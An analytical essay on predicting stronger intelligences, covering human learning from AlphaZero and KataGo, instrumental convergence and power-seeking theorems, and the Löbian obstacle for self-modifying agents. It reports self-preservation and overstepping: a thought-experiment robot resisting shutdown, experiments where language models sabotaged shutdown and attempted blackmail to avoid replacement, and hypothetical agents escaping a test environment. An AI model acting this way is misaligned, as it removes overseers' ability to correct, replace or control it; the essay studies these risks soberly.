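Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or explained the moves in words.

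| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The journal article gives the last of the four final scores as 7 out of 15, but the gain it reports fits the score of 7 out of 16 in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

A grandmaster solved a puzzle by choosing AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the best human players could predict a stronger one. After the grandmasters studied examples of the same ideas, their scores rose from 25 to 46 per cent, which means they still missed more than half of the moves. The positions were difficult, though, and the grandmasters would surely do better in ordinary ones.

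In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakened the protection of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. An amateur can follow this explanation, but the grandmaster, a world champion, didn't find the move. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

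Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If the teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make a chance result very unlikely. But eight rises and two falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is then probably real, but much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

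The study also had no comparison group that took both tests without the teaching in between. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it because they routinely look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept, and a larger one would be hard to run with world champions.

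### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go provides a far larger sample. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. Each decision's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 52 per cent chance of winning after its own move and 49 per cent after the professional's, the decision scores 97.

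The scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017. Players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves, so the gap almost disappeared.

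Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If gains of 0.6 percentage points per move simply add up, they raise a player's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points against an opponent who hasn't improved.

Shin and colleagues found evidence that professional Go players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Even after they excluded the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had improved. Quality also rose at moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games had diverged from every earlier game by move 21. It rose too in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

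These tests make it very unlikely that players were just reciting whole openings, but they are less effective at ruling out memorised fragments. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner of the board, so a player can repeat one in a game that is new because of moves in another corner. Some of the improvement in new positions could therefore come from memorising better fragments, which is still learning, but not the same as learning to judge a position as the program does.

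KataGo also judged the moves, so players who adopted its opinions would score higher even where those opinions were wrong. Its strength in ordinary play suggests that this matters little, but the scores aren't an independent standard. The timing can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, although a sudden rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain otherwise. Despite their article's title, Shin and colleagues leave open whether playing new moves made the decisions better.

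### Human and computer teams

Experts can also use a stronger program during the game. Vinge suggested in 1993 that some chess tournaments should admit teams of people and computers. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wanted to know whether a person could use their strength "to get something even better".

For a while, people could improve on the play of strong chess programs by working with them. In 2005, Playchess held an online "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs running several engines on ordinary computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the engines and comparing the moves they suggested, which he thought mattered more than strength at chess.

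Engines have since become much stronger, so a human partner who overrules the engine is now usually making a mistake, and a partner who always agrees with it adds nothing. Partners also have little opportunity to show an advantage in their results, because nearly all games between the leading players in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, now end in draws.

People can still contribute by choosing how a program is set up, as Kaufman does when he picks Leela's networks for games at odds. They can also watch for the program's known mistakes. If an amateur took over from KataGo whenever a ring of stones appeared, the pair should survive attacks that beat KataGo alone. The amateur would not need to predict or understand KataGo's other moves. But before 2022, an amateur watching KataGo surround a small group that looked doomed would have had no reason to interrupt.

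## Predicting a superintelligence's subgoals without its tactics

An amateur can protect KataGo from ring attacks only because someone has already found the weakness. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of its behaviour to study. Forecasts of what it would do have to start from something more general, usually the idea that some things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who knows nothing about a stranger's plans can still guess that more money would help with them.

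Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals, which they want for their own sake, will pursue many of the same subgoals, such as gaining resources, as means to those goals. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had chosen it, but if the thesis is right, people could foresee part of what a superintelligence will do without knowing its goal or its next move. This would be a limited exception to Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee the future beyond superhuman intelligence.

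### A chess robot that resists

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation he gave in March 2008, illustrates this with a robot that only wants to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. More matter, energy and computing time would help it play better, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts to get them. It will also guard its goal, because a future version that preferred another activity would not play chess.

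Omohundro expects such a system to want to improve itself, since a better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would also last, so the system has a reason to understand itself thoroughly before changing anything.

The argument assumes that the system reasons consistently about means and ends. Omohundro defends this with a theorem from economics, which says that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility can waste resources. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. They could travel in circles forever, spending time and energy on each trip without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would remove flaws like this before a rival could exploit them.

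This step is less secure than the rest. An agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them. Nick Bostrom makes this point about inconsistent beliefs, although he accepts most of Omohundro's conclusions.

### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If this is right, we could infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence, but Bostrom offers three grounds for predicting its behaviour anyway.

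Bostrom describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's goals. The first, which he also suggested in his 1998 exchange with Vinge, is to ask what goal its builders intend. This is a good guide if they succeed in giving the system that goal. The second is to ask whether the system inherited its motives from a human. A system made by copying a person's brain in software might keep that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. The third is to look for convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons to pursue a subgoal that hold for a wide range of final goals. This method can be used even if the designers are incompetent and the system wasn't copied from a human.

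Predictions of an agent's subgoals should become more reliable as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it achieve its goals. A superintelligence's subgoals might therefore be easier to predict than a person's, even if its tactics are harder to predict.

Bostrom lists five convergent subgoals, and for each he also describes conditions that would weaken the reason to pursue it.

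| Subgoal | Why it helps with most goals | When the reason is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | The agent is software and can make exact copies of itself |
| Keeping its final goals | A later self with other goals would work for something else | Adopting a new goal, such as keeping promises, would make others trust it |
| Better reasoning | It leads to better decisions | The agent has reliable advisers |
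| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Development would cost more than it gained |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals have already taken everything within reach |

The sea squirt is a natural exception to the third row. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

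Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns, whatever their goals, because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with them, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. Similarly, a system that resists shutdown need not be afraid of anything.

### The alien machine

Arbital gives an example of the same reasoning in reverse, where people infer intelligence from the means used. They find a giant alien machine and don't know what it is for. It has pipes made of hard metal, which would keep their shape, and superconducting cables, which carry electricity without losing any as heat. They can conclude that intelligent beings designed the machine, perhaps beings more intelligent than people, because these are efficient ways to do things that many different machines need to do. An observer can therefore be more certain of an agent's methods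 than of its goals.

The inference works because physics allows only a few good ways to move a fluid or an electric current, whatever the purpose, and because the finders know that physics. People in the eleventh century didn't know it, so they would have missed the significance of the cables, just as they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a good solution. Even finders who know the physics can't tell from efficient cables whether the machine is dangerous, because hospitals and weapons factories both need power.

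### One ending against three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the informal argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simple example, an agent can go left to a single end state or right to a junction that leads to any one of three other end states. Once it enters an end state, it stays there forever. Each state gives a fixed reward for every moment the agent spends in it, and the agent wants the highest average reward over an endless future. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so the agent heads for the end state with the highest reward.

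An observer knows the layout but not the rewards. Suppose that someone has drawn the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, for example as random numbers between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and by symmetry each end state has the same 1/4 chance of paying most. The agent goes right if the best one is among the three on that side, so

P(right) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

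If the right path led to a thousand end states, the probability would be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. The observer can be nearly certain that the agent will take the right path while having almost no idea which end state it will reach.

Now let the end state on the left be shutdown. A running agent can usually reach many other states, but once shut down it can reach none. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, when the player is about to run into a ghost, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it better to turn away, although most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

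"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state gives. A junction leading to two end states has a power of 2/3 for an agent that cares about the long run, because it can choose the better of two random numbers, so seeking power in this sense means keeping options open.

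The theorem doesn't require random rewards. If you assign any four different numbers, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, to the end states in every possible order, the largest is on the right in 18 of the 24 orders. The general result covers more complicated environments in which one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. At least as many of the rearranged rewards then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

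### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything, and that even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality and proves similar results for a wide range of decision-making procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

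The agent must also care about the distant future. If it cared only about the next moment, it would compare the reward at the left end state with the reward at the junction and be equally likely to go either way.

The theorem's most important assumption is that every arrangement of rewards is equally likely, but designers choose rewards deliberately. If they drew the four rewards at random between 0 and 1 and then added 0.5 to the reward for shutdown, the probability that shutdown is the best end state would rise from 25 to about 73 per cent. So the theorem describes what to expect when nobody has shaped the agent's goals, or when the shaping has failed in an unknown direction. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

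### Having power and pursuing it

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom is too quick to infer that agents will probably pursue whatever is useful to them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Whether an agent will pursue power depends on what it would have to give up, how likely it is to fail and what else it could do. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to make itself cleverer first.

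To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single decision between any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whether or not one of them involves gaining resources. However, he finds weaker tendencies for Sia to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires and acts that lead to more choices later.

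He illustrates the last of these with a game in which, each day, Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. She will take the first prize only if she prefers it to every later one. With four prizes and no other way for the game to end, she waits on the first day with probability 3/4, by the same calculation as at the fork. So Gallow mostly agrees with Turner and colleagues about the mathematics.

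They disagree about what it shows. Gallow points out that having more choices later is different from surviving. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to choose roulette, because it can lead to more choices. Getting rid of humanity might even leave her with fewer choices, since other people force decisions on her. An outcome can also be favoured and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

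There are two good replies to Gallow. First, money and computing power matter because of what an agent can do with them afterwards, so a single decision with nothing after it is a poor test of their value. His results about sequences of decisions are more relevant, and they partly support the thesis. Second, the roulette example assumes that every possible history of the world is equally likely to be what Sia wants most, including one in which she dies in the third round. An agent with a long project to finish, such as curing a disease, would take the safe option.

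But anyone who gives that reply can no longer claim to know nothing about the agent's goals. Gallow includes desires about the acts themselves because a system that loves calculating the digits of pi might dislike stopping to gather resources. He also doubts that random sampling is realistic, since training a system for a task should make it more likely to want to do that task. How far the thesis holds then depends on which goals real systems end up with, and neither side can settle that by proof.

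### When options cannot be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis against two critics, Gallow and the philosopher David Thorstad. Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a sequence of choices and chance events, and he assumes nothing about which final outcomes it prefers. He finds that power is a convergent subgoal under several definitions of power. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every set of options an agent might face, so the thesis often makes no prediction.

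Suppose there are six possible outcomes, A to F. A safe option lets the agent choose between A and B. A gamble gives it a 50 per cent chance of choosing any of the six, and otherwise leaves it with F. If the agent cares about only one outcome, the gamble is better in four of the six cases, because the safe option can't reach C, D, E or F. If the agent is happy with anything except one outcome it hates, the gamble is never better, and it is worse if the hated outcome is F. So we can't tell which option gives the agent more useful power without knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

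An option that let the agent choose any of the six outcomes for certain would avoid the problem, because no agent that cares only about the outcomes could do better. Tarsney argues that the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore more informative about the situation that worries people most than about ordinary ones. He does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and he thinks it is unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies from AI systems will be hard.

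### How much power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, contains the best-known version of that larger argument. Carlsmith argues that suitably strategic and intelligent agents will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, and that some badly designed ones might permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conclusion needs a much stronger premise than people usually defend. Power could help with many goals without many agents pursuing it, and the argument for catastrophe needs many agents to pursue it to the point of disempowering everyone else. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

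For the same reason, he thinks it isn't enough to show that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from what people want. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The dangerous systems are those that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, and those that give it a lot of weight but value something else even more. For example, a system might consider disempowering humanity as bad as losing a billion paperclips and still do it to make two billion.

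Bostrom gives a reason to worry about modest goals too. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless it sees some downside to checking or has something better to do. Thorstad argues that harm to people could be such a downside, so the two differ mainly over whether a highly capable system will see it as one.

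Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe. This is fair as a criticism of their arguments, but someone deciding whether to run a system has a different burden. Tarsney says that if most possible goals lead to power-seeking and designers can't be sure which goal a system has, then before using it they shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. A government could agree with Thorstad that the proof of catastrophe is missing and still want evidence that the artificial general won't seek power before giving it an army.

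### Timing, degree and method

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't predict when an agent will seek power. The agent in the theorem of Turner and colleagues cares about its average reward over an endless future, so a delay of any finite length doesn't lower that average. It could spend a thousand years somewhere else before going to its preferred end state. Real agents presumably care about delays, but the thesis doesn't establish how much. A system that has never tried to gain power may not want it, or it may be waiting for a better opportunity.

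Turner and colleagues also warn that their main theorem predicts where an agent will tend to end up, but not which actions it will take to get there. They do not yet have a formal account of when a power-seeking agent will reduce others' power. Bostrom likewise says that a superintelligence might pursue a predictable subgoal through a plan nobody would think of, perhaps using physical effects nobody has discovered.

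The artificial general's staff could still use such a forecast. They could expect the general to prefer keeping its command, its supplies and its present objectives, and so watch for attempts to protect them. They could not tell whether it would do this by persuading ministers, hiding bad news or winning so often that nobody wanted to replace it, so they might guard the supply depots and overlook the ministers. The forecast is more useful for deciding which powers to withhold at the start than for recognising a clever plan to obtain them.

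### Tests of AI systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. In an informal test, Thorstad gave this goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model won't take a badly worded goal literally, but a system's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a task to finish and the means to remove an obstacle.

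Several experiments in 2025 gave language models the means to resist shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, despite instructions not to. The rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions and their position in the prompt.

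Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, disputed that the earliest of these results were evidence of self-preservation. They thought the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. This is good evidence against a fixed urge to survive, but the thesis doesn't require one. Omohundro's chess robot also resists only because it has something left to do. The result suggests that, at least in that setting, adding a sentence to the instructions could counteract the tendency.

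In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional firm's email. The models learned that a manager planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded the situation was a test.

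The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such behaviour in ordinary use. The percentages therefore describe what models do when they have few alternatives, and are little help in estimating how often a model would be in that situation. The experiment is also a poor test of whether people can foresee an AI system's methods, because the researchers had planted the affair for the models to find.

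A better test of the thesis would leave the agents' methods open. Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of many AI agents in what it believes is a closed environment, and some of them get out and attack another company's computers. The thesis would have given the testers reason to expect the agents to seek information and access that might help with their task. They could not have used it to predict whether the agents would cooperate or which company they would attack.

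## An agent that must prove its successor safe

People who test AI agents mostly have to judge them by what they do. A program that designs its own successor can also read the successor's code and reason about it mathematically. If it could prove that the successor will achieve a goal, it would not have to rely on a record of good results or on general expectations about subgoals. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled an agent that requires such a proof. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this line of work in 2015.

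Demanding a proof looks less excessive if the agent will rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a fatal mistake, an agent that rewrites itself a million times has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the impact of a system that reaches superintelligence by modifying itself depends entirely on whether the original agent reasoned correctly about its modifications.

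### The cost of planning every choice

Suppose a program that runs a port crane can replace itself with a successor that plans better. The successor would make ten decisions about each ship, with ten options each time. The textbook way to value building the successor is backward induction. The program would find the best option in every situation that could arise at the tenth decision, use the values of those options to choose the best ones at the ninth, and work back to the first.

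Ten decisions with ten options each give ten billion possible paths, and 1,111,111,111 points at which the successor might have to choose. A computer that checked a million paths a second would finish in under three hours. With twenty decisions, it would need about three million years.

Even on a computer fast enough to finish it, the calculation would violate the Vingean principle, since the program could then run the crane just as well itself. The calculation can also be wrong about the successor, because it assumes the best choice at each point instead of the choice the successor would make. It would therefore give a successor with a hidden fault the same value as a sound one.

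*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a summer workshop at MIRI, defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose what to do now without fully planning what it will do later. An agent using backward induction cannot do this, because it must settle every later choice before comparing its present options. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a related difficulty for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Its model must fit inside that world, and a complete plan for a successor that thinks more than the agent does is unlikely to fit.

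### From a list of choices to "for every"

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model takes an action b only if it has proved that b leads to its goal, G. It writes its proofs in a formal theory, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The axioms have to cover arithmetic, the relevant parts of the world and the way programs run. If G is "the ship is empty by Friday and nobody has been hurt", the crane program may move a container only after proving in T that the move leads to G.

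Building a successor is also an action, so the same rule applies to it. Let A be the present program and B the successor. To keep the proof short, suppose B makes a single choice, b, which is a complete plan for unloading the ship. Before building B, A has to prove this statement:

for every b, if B does b, then G

The plan b appears only under the quantifier "for every", so A never has to name the plan that B will choose. The statement is the same length whether B has ten plans or ten billion. It also allows some of the available plans to be unsafe, such as one that drops a container on the quay, as long as B would never choose them.

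A therefore has to prove something about how B chooses. This seems easy if B, like A, acts only on proofs in T.

### Where the proof stops

A's proof would go like this:

1. Suppose B does b.
2. B acts only on proofs, so B has proved in T that if B does b, then G.
3. Whatever B has proved in T is true. So if B does b, then G.
4. B does b, so G.
5. None of this depended on which plan b was, so it holds for every b.

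A can establish line 2 by reading B's code, and lines 4 and 5 are elementary logic. Line 3 is harder, because A has to prove in T that if T proves a certain statement, then that statement is true. A already acts on what it proves in T, but that does not give it a proof of line 3.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory like T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. So A can reach line 3 for a particular plan only if T already contains a proof that the plan works, in which case A doesn't need to rely on B's reasoning. This is the Löbian obstacle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the same point about proof systems in general. A cannot escape the obstacle by adding an axiom that everything it proves is true, including what it proves with the new axiom, because the enlarged theory would be inconsistent. By a related theorem of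 Gödel's, no sufficiently powerful consistent theory can prove its own consistency.

A theory can, however, justify trust in a weaker one. The standard axioms of set theory, for example, can prove that any finite selection of those axioms is consistent, though not that the full set is. A could therefore build a successor that used a weaker theory, but if each generation has to use a weaker theory than the last, the line of successors may end. Two proposals avoid this. Marcello's waterfall uses an endless series of theories, each of which can justify trust in the next, while model polymorphism lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself for a subset of its goals.

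The waterfall has a flaw called the procrastination paradox. If G is "the ship is empty some day", an agent that trusts its successor to empty the ship can leave the job to it. The successor can do the same, and the ship may never be emptied. A modified waterfall and model polymorphism both avoid this flaw.

### A successor that thinks but does not act

A needs so much trust because it has to approve all of B's judgements in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts this with the easier problem of accepting another agent's judgement that one particular action is allowed. The paper suggests turning the harder problem into the easier one by forbidding B to act. B would then be an assistant that looks for proofs, and A would decide what to do with them.

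In the simplest version, B makes a plan for the ship and writes a full proof that the plan works. A checks the proof line by line and then moves the crane itself. A doesn't need line 3, because it has seen the proof. For a program that modifies itself, the paper suggests restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

This arrangement works only when A has time to check B's proof. If wind catches a container on the crane, there is no time for B to write a proof and A to read it. The paper acknowledges that the problem becomes much harder if the successor has to act.

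### Copies and notebooks

According to the MIRI workshop report, existing solutions already handled the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, which made their remaining flaws harder to see. The participants therefore looked for more demanding tests.

One test concerns an agent that must never do anything unsafe. If it cannot prove that its own later actions will be safe, destroying itself may be the only action it can prove safe. A waterfall agent can avoid this by replacing itself with a slightly different successor it can trust, but it then has reason to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code, even if nothing is wrong. Model polymorphism passes the test, at least formally, because it lets an agent trust its unmodified future self.

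In the imitation problem, the crane program faces a decision that would take hours to work out, and an exact copy in the next dock has just made the same decision about an identical ship. The program cannot justify doing what the copy did, even though the copy takes only actions that it has proved safe. It would have to reason that the action is safe because its copy proved it safe, which is line 3 again. Waterfall agents can trust their successors but not their equals. An agent using model polymorphism can trust a copy about future decisions, but not about the present one.

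One commenter on the workshop report thought an agent should refuse to imitate its copy. Suppose a being that can predict the agent perfectly tells it that it is about to take a certain action. The agent reasons that it takes only safe actions, so this one must be safe, and takes it. The prediction comes true, but the action could have been anything, and nobody has checked that it is safe. The commenter wanted a guarantee that some version of the agent had checked every decision. The report responded by adding a condition that the copy reached its decision on its own, not by imitating someone else. This seems to remove the danger, but the agent then has to know how its copy decided as well as what it did.

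The notebook problem concerns trust in a past self. An agent that is running out of memory proves a difficult and important statement, writes the statement in a notebook and forgets the proof. A week later it needs the statement again. The agent can tell from the notebook that it proved the statement, but it cannot conclude that the statement is true. It could have copied out the whole proof to check again, but a long proof takes up space, which the agent was short of.

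Nik Weaver suggested that an agent could act on "I have proved φ" exactly as it would act on φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. It would treat "I have proved that I have proved φ" the same way, and so on for any number of steps. This solves the notebook problem, because each reading of the notebook adds only another "I have proved that", and the agent's actions don't depend on how many there are. It doesn't solve the imitation problem, because after watching its copy, the agent can establish that the claim holds for some number of steps but not which number, so it has no particular claim to act on. It also doesn't remove the original Löbian obstacle.

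Human mathematicians routinely rely on their own notes, accepting a small risk that last week's proof was wrong. The agent in the model cannot accept such a risk, because it either has a proof or it doesn't.

### Good enough against best

The agent's rule also gives it no reason to look for the best action, since any action that provably leads to G will do. If the crane program can prove that a successor will empty the ship by Friday, it can build that successor, even if another would finish by Tuesday.

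Yudkowsky and Herreshoff recognise this as a limitation, and it is hard to remove. To choose the better of two successors, A would have to know how well each will do, but a proof that covers every plan B might choose establishes only a minimum standard that all those plans meet. Two successors with the same provable minimum look equally good to A, however different their results would be. A could raise the threshold to Thursday and see which successor still passed, but this would compare only what A can prove about them, and a more capable successor may be harder to prove things about.

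Proof and maximisation are compatible in principle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is the best available action by its own measure of expected value. The machine still has to prove how much a new program is worth without working out everything that program will do.

More recent theorems by Demski and colleagues apply to agents that maximise expected utility, and don't require the agent to prove that its actions will succeed. But the more realistic of their agents trusts itself largely by assumption. In the proof-based model, the reason for trust is explicit, since B acts only on proofs, but A can't use that reason.

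### Whether real agents need proofs

An obvious objection is that real AI systems don't decide what to do by proving theorems, and nobody can derive a trained neural network's behaviour from a short list of axioms. Löb's theorem may therefore be a problem only for the formal model, not for anything people will build.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they think proofs provide the best formal model available of reasoning about a successor in the abstract, and because this work may lead to insights that apply to more realistic agents. In their research agenda, they add that an agent might reserve proofs for its most dangerous decisions, such as changing its own code. Similarly, people use formal logic to check autopilot software but make most other decisions less rigorously.

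Soares and Fallenstein also compare their model of trust to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the tree of possible moves and countermoves. Nobody could run it to the end of the game, but it made clear what practical programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein hope that their model, though unrealistic, will be useful in the same way.

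The comparison is a fair reason to do the research, but it assumes that proof relates to trust as tree search relates to chess. Deep Blue did search a tree, though a smaller one. A trained neural network doesn't use a shorter version of A's proof to evaluate a successor, so it is less clear what the model would explain about the network.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that proofs about the real world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Such proofs have to start from assumptions that the book considers arbitrary, such as how likely different environments are and whether the agent's memory is reliable.

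The first part of this is right, because a proof that assumes a sensor on the crane works is no protection if the sensor is broken. But the conclusion is too strong, because a proof removes the risk of mistakes in the reasoning. If the assumptions have a 99 per cent chance of being true, a valid proof gives at least 99 per cent confidence in its conclusion. An informal argument from the same assumptions, with 50 steps and a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each, has only about a 60 per cent chance of being right throughout.

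### Trusting without certainty

If the Löbian obstacle comes from demanding certainty, an agent that reasons probabilistically might avoid it. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that such agents do avoid it. An agent of this kind could be 99.9 per cent confident that its successor's proofs are right, as people are about their own notes. But Armstrong did not show that these agents would trust their successors, and avoiding the obstacle does not by itself give them a reason to.

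Soares and Fallenstein are more pessimistic. They report that many obstacles of this type carry over to early probabilistic logics. One such system, by Paul Christiano, has a version of the procrastination paradox. When the workshop ended, its participants didn't know whether that system also had the Löbian obstacle. Much probably depends on how precisely an agent can refer to its own probabilities, so Armstrong's point may hold for only some designs.

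*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses a different kind of reasoner, a program that estimates quantities from the arguments it has seen and revises its estimates when it sees more. Suppose it learns that there is an argument that some quantity X is large, but doesn't see the argument itself. If it trusts its own way of reasoning, it should raise its estimate of X at once. This is close to the notebook problem, but Löb's theorem doesn't appear to prevent this kind of trust here. However, nobody can really investigate the proposal without a clearer idea of how such a program would work.

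Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on specific conditions about what an agent believes about its own beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls a logic "Löb-safe" if each kind of belief either breaks at least one of these conditions or drops the requirement that the beliefs be consistent. The paper constructs a logic of belief and knowledge in which the theorem can't be derived, and argues that this logic suits agents like people, who have incomplete information about their surroundings. This removes the contradiction, but A would still need another reason to think that B reasons well.

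### Changes that carry their own proofs

Another possibility is to leave the successor's future reasoning out of the proof and require a separate proof for every change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this to programs that can inspect and modify themselves. In this scheme, a proposer suggests changes to the system and a gate accepts or rejects them. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody needs to trust it. It must attach to each change whatever evidence the gate requires, such as a proof. The gate should ideally be small and mechanical.

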